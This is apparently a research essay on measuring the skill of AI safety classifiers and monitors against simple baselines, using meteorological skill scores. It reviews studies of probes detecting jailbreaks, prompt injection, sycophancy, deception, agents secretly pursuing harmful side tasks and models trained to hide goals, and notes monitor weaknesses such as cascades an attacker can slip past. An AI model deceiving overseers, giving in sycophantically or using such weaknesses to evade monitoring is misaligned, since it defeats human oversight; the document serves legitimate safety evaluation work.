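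**Word-based rules.** A keyword list flags any message that contains a listed term. A word-count classifier learns a weight for each word from labelled examples and adds up the weights of the words in the message, ignoring their order. Neither would detect an attack that refers to chemical reagents as food flavourings unless it already treated the names of those flavourings as suspicious. If a safety classifier fails to beat these rules, it may be responding to the same surface features, or the test set may contain too few disguised attacks to show its advantage.

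**A small prompted model** requires no training, so comparing a classifier with it shows whether the developer's labelled data and engineering have improved on prompting alone. The prompted model can also cost more to run than the classifier, in which case matching its performance can be a good result. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes, for example, only matched prompted models but were far cheaper to run.

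An operator with a working system usually decides whether to change anything by comparing the new classifier with the one already in use. This comparison also saves labelling. When the two classifiers give the same verdict on a case, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the difference in their error counts.

All these comparisons should use the same cases and, for classifiers with thresholds, the same false alarm rate. Any baseline that needs training should use the same training data as the classifier. Measured gains over word-count classifiers and prompted models vary widely and need separate discussion.

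A developer could also combine the simpler baselines in the table, as Murphy's rule suggests. A CLIPER model for safety would be a regression on the topic's base rate, the account's recent verdicts, the number of suspicious words and perhaps the length of the message. It would capture everything that can be predicted without understanding the request, so beating it would be stronger evidence that a classifier understands requests than beating each predictor separately.

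### Repeating the last verdict

Suppose that in the earlier example of one million interactions, 1,000 of them harmful, the message after a harmful one from the same account is also harmful 30% of the time. A persistence rule flags a message whenever the account's previous message was harmful. Ignoring the first message from each account, it catches 300 of the 1,000 harmful messages and misses the 700 that begin a run of harmful messages. It also raises about 700 false alarms, one after each run ends.

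The persistence rule makes 1,400 errors, compared with 1,000 for never flagging. The formulas above predict this result because the correlation is only about 0.3. They apply to yes-or-no events once every error is multiplied by *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. Persistence would make fewer errors than never flagging if more than half of harmful messages were followed by another harmful message.

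Yet the flags are informative. Their precision is 30%, compared with 9% for the monitor in the earlier example. The best mix would assign a 30% chance of harm to each flagged message and 0.07% to each unflagged one. Its mean squared error is 9% lower than that of assigning 0.1% to every message.

The persistence rule flags about 0.07% of harmless messages, so the developer can set the monitor's threshold to flag the same share. If the monitor then catches only 30% of the harmful messages, it detects no more of them than the rule does from the account's history, even though flagging messages at random would have caught fewer than 0.1%. The monitor might still catch messages that the rule misses, such as an account's first harmful one, and those could justify using both.

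A persistence baseline needs past verdicts that don't come from the classifier. If it uses the classifier's own earlier flags, its skill depends on the classifier's. Human reviewers can supply better verdicts, but usually for only some messages and after a delay. The hurricane center faces a similar problem with CLIPER5, which it can run either on the storm data available at the time or on positions that analysts correct later. The corrected data make the baseline substantially more accurate. Cangialosi and colleagues consider it fairer to judge real-time forecasts against a baseline that uses real-time data. By the same reasoning, an account's history should include only verdicts that existed when the new message arrived.

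Few published studies appear to have tested persistence baselines on safety data. One exception is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which evaluates whole models rather than classifiers. It predicts how often a new model will misbehave by having the model reply to a random sample of real traffic and measuring the rate of each kind of misbehaviour. The study compared these predictions with a persistence forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previously deployed model.

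Simulation beat the naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. We would expect this from the formulas, since the naive forecast is hard to beat when rates change little. The evidence that simulation helps with large changes is weak, because if each comparison were a coin toss, simulation would still win at least 8 of 11 about 11% of the time. Before release, when a forecast would be most useful, a developer also cannot know which categories will change most.

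The simulation did better against a more common method, which estimates rates from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. If the study had used only that baseline, the simulation would have looked more clearly better.

### The latest score or the whole history

Within a single conversation or reply, a monitor can score the text repeatedly as the model produces it, then either act on the latest score or analyse the whole sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches.

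Their simple method, called CRC Monitor after "conformal risk control", raises an alarm the first time a safety score from a separate model, the verifier, falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers use examples with known outcomes to set the threshold as high as possible without exceeding a chosen limit on false alarms. They add a small correction for the limited number of examples. With 99 safe examples and a 20% limit, the threshold may produce at most 19 false alarms, because (19 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 20%.

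The more complicated method, e-valuator, trains a separate statistical model for every step. Each model uses all the scores so far to estimate whether the output is more likely to turn out well or badly, and the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence against the output is strong enough. Both methods received the same scores and examples.

The researchers tested them on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, where an alarm should mean a wrong answer, and on two collections of harmful exchanges. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and Anthropic Red Teaming contains longer conversations in which people tried to draw harmful replies from a model. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives these approximate results for a 20% limit on false alarms:

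| Test | Detection rate, CRC Monitor | Detection rate, e-valuator | Share of output before alarm, CRC Monitor | Share of output before alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

In three of the four tests, the history of scores added almost nothing to the detection rate. On Anthropic Red Teaming it added 22 percentage points, although the alarms came much later. The verifiers may explain the difference. FineHarm's verifier was trained specifically to spot harm in unfinished text, while Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored the red-teaming conversations. Combining several scores should help more if single scores are unreliable.

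CRC Monitor is not a pure persistence rule, because the verifier reads the whole text up to each point and even the latest score reflects what came before. The results therefore show that a history of *scores* often adds little, but not how much a classifier gains from reading earlier messages.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested scores taken from the probabilities that the Mistral model assigned to the words it wrote. These scores need almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. With the false alarm limit near 30%, monitors that used the separate verifier caught over 90% of wrong math solutions, while those that used the model's own probabilities caught about half.

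### Does a strong baseline hide progress?

A classifier can improve steadily and still show little skill if its baseline is already good or improves at the same pace. The label "no skill" can also mislead. Lloyd-Hughes and colleagues describe ENSO-CLIPER, a no-skill baseline, as arguably one of the more successful El Niño models, and they improved on it by averaging 18 variants. Anyone who always used the best available naive model as the baseline would then have had to switch to the averaged version, and new skill scores would not have been comparable with past ones.

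The hurricane center deals with this by keeping an old baseline. The current version of CLIPER5 uses data on Atlantic storms from 1931 to 2004, so its method stays the same while the forecasts improve. Critics have recommended replacing it with a combination of modern forecasting models because they consider CLIPER5 a poor measure of how difficult storms are to forecast. The center replied with an unpublished study of 1990 to 2009, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the yearly variation in the center's own errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baseline is suitable for whole seasons and probably less useful for single storms.

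It makes sense to report skill against both a fixed weak baseline and a strong current one. On 135 two-day Atlantic forecasts from 2025, the National Hurricane Center's average error was 49.2 nautical miles, compared with 191.0 for CLIPER5, the weak baseline, and 41.4 for an AI model from Google DeepMind. The center's skill was 74% against CLIPER5 and −19% against the DeepMind model. The first figure shows how much forecasting has improved, and the second is useful to someone deciding which forecast to follow.

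Fixed baselines such as keyword lists are less dependable for safety classifiers than CLIPER5 is for storm forecasts, because attackers, unlike storms, adapt to the baseline. If users learn to avoid the listed words, the list catches less, and a classifier's skill relative to it rises even if the classifier has not improved. Publishing the detection and false alarm rates of both would show whether the classifier got better or the list got worse.

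Breaking results down can also reveal progress that an overall comparison misses. In the 1997–98 El Niño, the US government model had an overall skill of −0.05, but its forecasts of the onset, six to eight months ahead, had an error 31% lower than ENSO-CLIPER's. Its forecasts of the decay had an error more than three times as large.

### Choosing the baseline before the results

Such breakdowns also let researchers pick the result they prefer. Landsea and Knaff trace a news report in *Science* that models had "won big" on the 1997–98 El Niño to an analysis that covered only the onset. The choice of baseline offers the same freedom. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful requests at a 0.1% false alarm rate, and its developer has tested four baselines at that rate:

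| Baseline | Detection rate | Classifier's skill in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at random | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| Keyword list | 40% | 0.67 |
| Small prompted model | 65% | 0.43 |
| Classifier in use | 75% | 0.20 |

The numbers are invented, but all four skill scores would be correct. A developer who saw them before writing the report could publish only the first.

A critic can bias the comparison in the other direction by trying many baselines and keeping whichever scores highest on the test. Suppose five keyword lists each catch 50% of harmful requests in the long run, and their errors are independent. On a test with 100 harmful cases, the best of the five will catch about 56% on average, six points more than its long-run rate, purely by luck. Murphy's rule to use the most accurate naive method is therefore safest when evaluators identify that method on separate data, before they look at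 the test set.

Meteorologists limit these choices in several ways. Knaff and Landsea lowered ENSO-CLIPER's scores on past data to the level they expected on new data, and they froze the model after developing it. It had been running in real time since late 1996, before the El Niño began, so they could not have fitted it to that event, on which it beat the other models. The World Meteorological Organization recommends a standard skill score for seasonal forecasts, with climatology as the baseline, and specifies how to calculate persistence. Lloyd-Hughes and colleagues followed both conventions and reported persistence beside their own model at every lead time.

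A developer of safety classifiers could do the same by naming the baselines, their training data and the false alarm rate in advance, then publishing every comparison. If a better baseline turns up later, as it did for El Niño, the developer can add it to the report, as long as the report keeps the original comparisons and marks the new one as a later addition.

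## How much safety classifiers have added over simple baselines

A classifier can add value by detecting harm more accurately than the baseline, by matching the baseline's accuracy at lower cost, or by making different mistakes, so that the two together work better than either alone. Studies since 2025 have found examples of all three. The gains in accuracy range from large to nonexistent, depending on how the researchers trained the baseline and where the test cases came from.

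### From AUC to skill

Most of these studies report the AUC. A perfect AUC is 1, so the general skill formula becomes

skill = (AUC − baseline AUC) / (1 − baseline AUC)

One minus the AUC is the share of harmful–harmless pairs that a classifier ranks in the wrong order. The skill is therefore the fraction of the baseline's ranking errors that the classifier removes. Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors, as does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99, so both improvements have a skill of 0.5.

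The skill score becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. If the baseline's AUC is 0.98, a change of 0.01 in the classifier's AUC shifts its skill score by 0.5. Like the AUC itself, the skill score can hide large differences at low false alarm rates.

The usual trained baseline is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives each word in a text a number, which is higher the more often the word occurs in that text and the rarer it is in other texts. A word-count classifier then uses these numbers instead of raw counts.

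A linear probe is the same kind of classifier as a word-count baseline but uses a language model's activations instead of word counts, so comparing the two shows what the activations contribute. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested four text-only baselines for its probes: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, strings of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. It used the character strings as its baseline because they performed best. Testing several versions makes it less likely that a probe wins only because the baseline was badly set up.

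### Word counts and sycophancy

A sycophantic model abandons a correct or neutral position when the user objects. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built short conversations to provoke this behavior. In each one, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user replies with a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the assistant's next reply. GPT-5 judged whether the reply gave in, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels.

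Each of the four datasets had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations and, as a control, TF-IDF classifiers on the text of the replies.

| Model and type of claim | TF-IDF AUC | Probe AUC | Skill of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Llama, facts | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
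| Llama, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The first skill score means very little because both AUCs are rounded, so the true skill could be anywhere from 0 to 0.57, and because each test split held only about 100 replies. The result for Llama's opinions is the best evidence that activations contain information that is missing from the words.

Word counts probably did so well because of how the researchers prepared the replies. To remove irrelevant text, they had a language model cut each reply down to the part that stated the assistant's position. The remaining text was often a stock phrase. In their examples, Gemma writes "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" when it gives in and "Okay, I understand you disagree" when it doesn't. Such phrases would make up less of a longer, uncut reply. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemma probes may rely partly on the same surface features.

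The probes also needed training examples of the same form of sycophancy they were tested on. On Llama, a probe trained on factual claims had an AUC of only 0.61 on opinions, and one trained on opinions had an AUC of 0.70 on factual claims. TF-IDF classifiers trained on matching examples reached 0.84 on opinions and 0.88 on factual claims. A developer with a few hundred relevant labels would do better with a TF-IDF classifier than with a probe trained on a different form of sycophancy.

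### Word counts, toxicity and jailbreaks

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) trained probes on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to detect toxic prompts, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and text that a moderator would remove. It also tested sentiment, a non-safety task that depends more on how words combine, as in "not bad". The TF-IDF baseline used up to 10,000 words and word pairs.

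The work mainly aimed to move probes from one model to another. The researchers ran the same unlabelled texts through both models, learned a mapping from one set of activations to the other, and used it to translate the probes. The table shows the probes' results on their original model and after a move to the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Task | TF-IDF AUC | Original probe AUC | Skill | Moved probe AUC | Skill |
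|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.75 | 0.952 | 0.51 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.981 | 0.974 | −0.37 | 0.932 | −2.58 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.13 | 0.836 | −0.30 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.85 | 0.966 | 0.80 |

On toxicity, the original probe removed three-quarters of the baseline's ranking errors. On jailbreaks, it did about as well as word counts. Its skill there was −0.37, but the underlying difference was only 0.007, which is too small to matter. The moved probe was clearly worse than word counts on jailbreaks, and the score of a probe moved to Mistral 7B, a model from a different company, fell to 0.669.

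Lee and Kondor point out that TF-IDF was trained on all the labelled examples, about 5,000 for toxicity, while the moved probes needed no labels for the new model. With only 25 labels, TF-IDF reached 0.668 on toxicity. But because the labels describe the texts rather than the model, a developer who has enough labels to train the original probe can train TF-IDF on them too, and a word-count classifier doesn't have to be moved when the model changes.

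The researchers built a second test, in which harmful and harmless examples had similar vocabularies, to see how much TF-IDF depended on telltale words. This test again used the probe moved to Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Task | Standard test: TF-IDF, probe | Skill | Matched vocabulary: TF-IDF, probe | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904, 0.951 | 0.49 | 0.706, 0.852 | 0.50 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.982, 0.934 | −2.67 | 0.828, 0.778 | −0.29 |
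| Moderation | 0.867, 0.836 | −0.23 | 0.725, 0.767 | 0.15 |

Lee and Kondor conclude that the probes are more robust than word counts, since on toxicity TF-IDF lost 20 points of AUC and the probe lost 10. The skill scores suggest otherwise, because both classifiers made about three times as many ranking errors on the matched test as on the standard one, so the probe's relative advantage stayed the same. On jailbreaks, word counts remained ahead even with matched vocabularies.

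A third test removed every example that contained any of the 50 words TF-IDF found most predictive. On toxicity, TF-IDF fell to 0.751 and the probe rose to 0.969, a skill of 0.88. This test is biased towards the probe, because it deletes the cases TF-IDF handles best and keeps those the probe handles best. The test could not be run on jailbreaks because every jailbreak example contained at least one of the 50 words. Lee and Kondor take that as a sign that a small vocabulary defines jailbreaks in this benchmark. Prompt length may also contribute, because a long prompt is likely to contain a word from almost any list of 50.

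### A test on unfamiliar text

Probes did much better than word counts when the test text came from different sources than the training text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. The test used six other collections, including medical records, posts about mental health and attempts to draw harmful replies from a model. GPT-4o also labelled the test cases, and half of those in each collection were high-stakes.

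The best probe design, using activations from Llama 3.3 70B, had a mean AUC of 0.916. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same synthetic examples did far worse. McKenzie and colleagues show its results in a chart without numbers, so we can only estimate a range for the probe's skill. It would be 0.58 if TF-IDF had scored 0.80, and 0.72 if TF-IDF had scored 0.70.

Some of that advantage comes from the training data. The researchers had used a word-count classifier to find and delete examples in which words like "minor" or "trivial" gave the answer away. That was a sensible way to make the probe learn more than vocabulary, but it also removed the clues TF-IDF depends on. The rest is more relevant to deployment. TF-IDF can only use words that appeared in its training examples, while a probe can use what the underlying model learned from a much larger body of text.

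The probe still reacted to single words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language could also make it miss a harmful request, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering".

### Easy task or flawed test?

A word-count baseline can score well because the task is easy. If people who attempt jailbreaks copy a few well-known templates, a classifier that recognises the wording of those templates will work in practice, at least until attackers change it. The baseline can also score well because of how researchers built the test. If one language model wrote all the harmful examples, or if the harmful and harmless examples came from different websites, the baseline may be detecting where a text came from rather than whether it is harmful.

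The test set alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Evaluators need labelled cases from a new source, and they need to run both classifiers on them without retraining:

| What happens on the new cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF keeps its score | The task is easy, and a word-count rule may be enough |
| TF-IDF loses its advantage and the classifier keeps its score | The classifier learned something more general than vocabulary |
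| Both scores fall sharply | The original test rewarded features that were specific to it |

McKenzie and colleagues got results similar to the second row, but they trained on a single source and did not report how TF-IDF performed on held-out examples from that source.

The third row may describe some research on deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard deception probe, trained on simple factual statements, on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies by Gemma 2 9B. The probe's mean AUC was 0.689. Probes trained on four-fifths of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The researchers argue that deception takes different forms, each of which needs its own probe. But the near-perfect scores could also arise if each dataset had quirks that a probe can learn. Testing a TF-IDF baseline on the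 same splits would help distinguish between these explanations.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes with dozens of instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probe that did best on a small validation sample averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets, for a skill of 0.10 over the standard probe. Picking the best probe separately for each dataset gave 0.797, for a skill of 0.35. The 0.35 is an upper limit on the expected gain, because the researchers chose each dataset's probe by its score on the test data.

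Another diagnostic is how many words a classifier needs. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trained word-based classifiers on several safety tasks with vocabularies of different sizes. On three of them, classifiers using only the 100 most informative words reached 84% to 93% of the F1 score achieved with 20,000 words. On toxicity, F1 stopped improving at about 0.51, compared with 0.15 for flagging everything. The paper attributes this ceiling to the dataset, but a classifier that uses word order and context might still exceed it.

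Researchers can also design the test so that vocabulary and source are less useful to a classifier. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. It compares each attack with a "clean twin" and measures false alarms on look-alikes and harmless instructions. A classifier that recognises only the attack's setting would score the twin just as high. Combining datasets from different sources makes vocabulary and source more useful, as the next section shows with 18 datasets of prompt attacks.

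### A small encoder against a reasoning model

Some safety classifiers write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether this helps. Na trained LeanGuard, a text classifier with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 labelled conversations and compared it with GuardReasoner, a model with 1.24 billion parameters whose developers had trained it on the same conversations together with written reasoning.

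LeanGuard had an average F1 of 82.90 out of 100, and GuardReasoner had 82.05. LeanGuard closed only 5% of the gap between GuardReasoner and a perfect score, so their accuracy is best described as equal. But GuardReasoner takes roughly 100 times as much compute to run, because it has to generate about a hundred tokens (words or word fragments), while LeanGuard only reads the text once.

LeanGuard and GuardReasoner also differ in architecture and pretraining text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. To isolate it, Na trained the same Llama 3.2 1B model with and without the written reasoning, and it scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When he had GuardReasoner regenerate its reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only 5% of inputs, which suggests that its answer was usually fixed before it began to write.

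LeanGuard and GuardReasoner have similar F1 scores but differ greatly at a strict threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. In the earlier example of one million interactions, LeanGuard would catch 448 of the 1,000 harmful ones and GuardReasoner would catch 101, each with 9,990 false alarms. GuardReasoner's stated probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so they rank the doubtful cases poorly. Na draws no firm conclusion about reasoning in general. The benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and policies with many interacting rules might give a different result.

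### General models against specialised products

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA. In early 2025, CeSIA researchers tested specialised misuse detectors, including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. As a baseline, they gave general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 a one-line instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The general-purpose models did better than all the specialised detectors.

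The test had 990 direct questions, split equally among benign, borderline and harmful ones, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten with jailbreak techniques. Some products responded to the jailbreak technique rather than the question. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard flagged none of the direct questions in some of the most dangerous categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and hacking. Some products flagged every question in a jailbreak template, including one asking for a hot chocolate recipe.

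The BELLS score gives 25% of its weight to detecting disguised harmful prompts, 25% to detecting direct harmful prompts and 50% to not flagging direct benign prompts. Flagging nothing and flagging everything would therefore both score 50%. The score leaves out disguised benign prompts, so a product loses nothing for flagging a disguised request for a hot chocolate recipe. A rule that flagged every jailbreak format in the test, whatever the question inside, would score 75%, so 75% is a more demanding baseline than 50%.

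The benchmark compares products as a customer might use them, but it cannot show that specialised training is a mistake. Several of the products were designed to detect jailbreaks or prompt injection, not harmful content in general. The best of them, NVIDIA's NeMo, is a set of instructions around an older general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score also excludes running costs, and all of these results predate the current generation of products and models.

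### The same accuracy for less

Most of the evidence for probes is about saving compute. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probe with language models prompted to classify each conversation. The probe was about as accurate as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B. The paper gives two AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.929 and 0.970, so the probe's skill against it is either −0.18 or −1.8. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

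The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model and 140 billion for the 70-billion-parameter one, a reduction by a factor of one million or more. This saving applies only when the operator already runs the model being monitored and can read its activations. Someone who buys access to a model through an online interface usually can't use a probe.

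In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, using prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They trained every classifier on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The baselines were standalone classifiers built from smaller models in the same family, and the measure was the AUC over false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential.

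| Method | Cost, as a share of the main model's | Closest standalone classifier | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the last layer of the main model | 4.25% | Large | 25% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between small and medium | 2% to 9% |
| Probe with a plain average | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest | 0.6% |

The two probes in the table have the same weights and differ only in how they combine scores. A plain average over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage. The better version keeps a running average of the token scores, giving half the weight to the newest token, and reports the highest value it reaches.

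These results may slightly favor the low-compute methods. The researchers note that longer training could have improved the small standalone classifiers. The attacks in the test also came from people trying to defeat other classifiers, so the study does not show how well a probe would withstand an attacker targeting it directly.

### Errors that differ

A classifier that performs no better than a baseline can still be worth adding to it. Suppose an existing classifier catches 80% of harmful cases at a 0.5% false alarm rate and 84% at a 1% rate, and a new one performs identically. If their errors are independent, flagging every case that either one flags at the 0.5% setting will miss only 4% of harmful cases (20% of 20%), with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The existing classifier alone misses 16% at that rate. If the two make exactly the same errors, the pair still misses 20%, and adding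 the new classifier doesn't help.

Real classifiers fall between these extremes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts. A probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, so combining the probe with one small text classifier stopped more attacks than a combination of text classifiers that used more compute. On its own, the probe did almost as well as the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

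McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern when they sent the conversations on which the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned model with one billion parameters was less accurate than the probe, but the combination was more accurate than either. Prompting the small model instead of fine-tuning it made the results much worse, and no combination improved on the best result of the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers identified uncertain cases by how close their scores were to the median, which makes sense when half of the test cases are high-stakes. But almost everything in live traffic is harmless, so the median case would be an obviously harmless one.

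In Anthropic's study of monitors that use little compute, a weak first stage could slightly improve a strong classifier even without averaging. The first stage passed on only suspicious prompts, which screened out many harmless ones that the strong classifier would have flagged by mistake. But an attacker could exploit this arrangement, because a harmful prompt that the weak stage misses never reaches the strong one.

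Researchers can also train a second classifier to find the first one's errors. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) did this with probes on the internal state of existing safety classifiers. Depending on the classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the safety classifier had missed. A control that used only short word sequences from the text caught 7% to 56%, trailing the probe by at least 21 percentage points in all six comparisons. The paper cites a critique which found that such word sequences do about as well as probes at detecting malicious prompts. The new result does not contradict the critique, because predicting a classifier's mistakes is a different task.

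### Activations against text alone

The comparisons with TF-IDF test whether a probe beats a crude analysis of the text. A harder test is whether it beats a capable language model that reads the same text carefully. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on AI agents that had secretly received a harmful side task alongside their main task. The agents worked in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, and the monitors had to detect the steps that served the side task.

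The researchers trained their probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 conversations with and without deliberate falsehoods. To check an agent, they added a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and filled in the answer "Yes" or "No" themselves. They measured suspicion as the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The competing monitors were language models that read the agent's actions, but not its private reasoning, and scored each step from 0 to 100.

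| Environment | Best text monitor, AUC | Best probe, AUC | Skill of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.43 |
| BashArena | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.17 |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the difference was much larger. With Qwen 3.5 397B as the agent, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot. But for one of the three largest agents, the probes did not beat the text monitors in AUC on SHADE-Arena.

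This is good evidence that a developer can get excellent monitoring from a probe that takes little compute, but weaker evidence that activations hold information that the text does not. The probes learned from a very large set of labelled examples, while the text monitors worked from instructions. Training a text classifier on the same examples would show how much of the gain came from the training. The comparison also excludes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are among the strongest potential monitors, because their providers blocked many of the requests.

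Hollinsworth and colleagues isolated the value of activations more directly with models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying, so a text monitor given only the denial cannot do better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. The activation probes had AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

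A stronger baseline than chance is to ask the model whether it told the truth and use the probability it assigns to each answer. This self-report had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, and the probe had 0.908, so on average the probe did no better than a method that requires no training. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probes caught more than self-report did at a 1% false alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, for harmful requests, monitors of a model's internal state did no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate.

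Earlier comparisons were just as mixed. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, probes have matched or beaten text monitors at predicting unsafe replies from a model's reasoning and at catching deliberately false answers to dangerous questions. They also report that access to activations did not help an AI agent that audits other models. They count a 2025 study by Parrack and colleagues among the favourable results, but Natarajan and colleagues stress that the deception probes in that study often flagged fiction and role-play.

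More elaborate ways of reading activations have not clearly helped either. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many separate features meant to be easier to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues chose plain probes instead, citing Kantamneni and others (2025), who questioned how reliable such features are for monitoring.

Training data seems to explain some of the disagreement. Earlier in 2026, one team tested probes on seven of the eight hidden-goal models and found the probes ineffective, but probes trained on FIBS detected most of the same hidden goals. On the sabotage tests, accuracy kept rising as the researchers added training data, up to the full set. A probe may therefore fail to beat its baseline because its training examples were too few or too narrow, even if the activations contain the information it needs.

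## Skill that comes from mixing test sets

When a benchmark combines a mostly harmful dataset with a mostly harmless one, a classifier can score well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Meteorologists have the same problem when they combine forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras studied this problem after Hamill obtained an implausibly good score for wind forecasts five days ahead. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) shows that the usual calculation can give a high skill score even where the weather is impossible to predict.

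### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Hamill and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands. The daily maximum temperature on each varies randomly around the island's own average, with a standard deviation of 1, and nothing helps predict it. One island's average is above zero and the other's is the same distance below. The task is to forecast whether the maximum temperature will be above zero. Each forecast probability is the share of 100 random draws from the island's own climate that are above zero.

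These forecasts only restate the climate, so their skill should be zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored both islands together. The skill was zero when the climates were identical, but it rose on all three measures tested as the climates became more different. The table shows the effect for forecasts that state each island's exact event frequency.

| Distance of each average from zero | Event frequency, warm island | Event frequency, cool island | Pooled Brier skill score | Pooled AUC |
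|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The inflated skill comes from the baseline. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Over both islands together the event occurs half the time, so the pooled climatology forecasts 50% everywhere and has a Brier score of 0.25. An islander would instead forecast their own island's frequency. When the islands' averages are +1 and −1, doing this on both islands gives a Brier score of 0.1335, and the skill is 1 − 0.1335/0.25 = 0.47. The AUC rises for a similar reason. A day with the event probably comes from the warm island, where every forecast is high.

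The same inflation affects forecasts that do have skill. If the climates differ enough, good and mediocre forecasts both score close to 1 and are hard to tell apart.

### Scoring each group against its own base rate

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group of cases separately, against that group's own event frequency:

skill in a group = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts in the group) / (Brier score of always stating the group's own frequency)

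Anyone who needs a single number can average the group scores, weighting each by its number of cases. On the islands, both group scores are 1 − 0.1335/0.1335 = 0, so the average is also 0. Averaging the AUCs of the islands in the same way gives 0.5.

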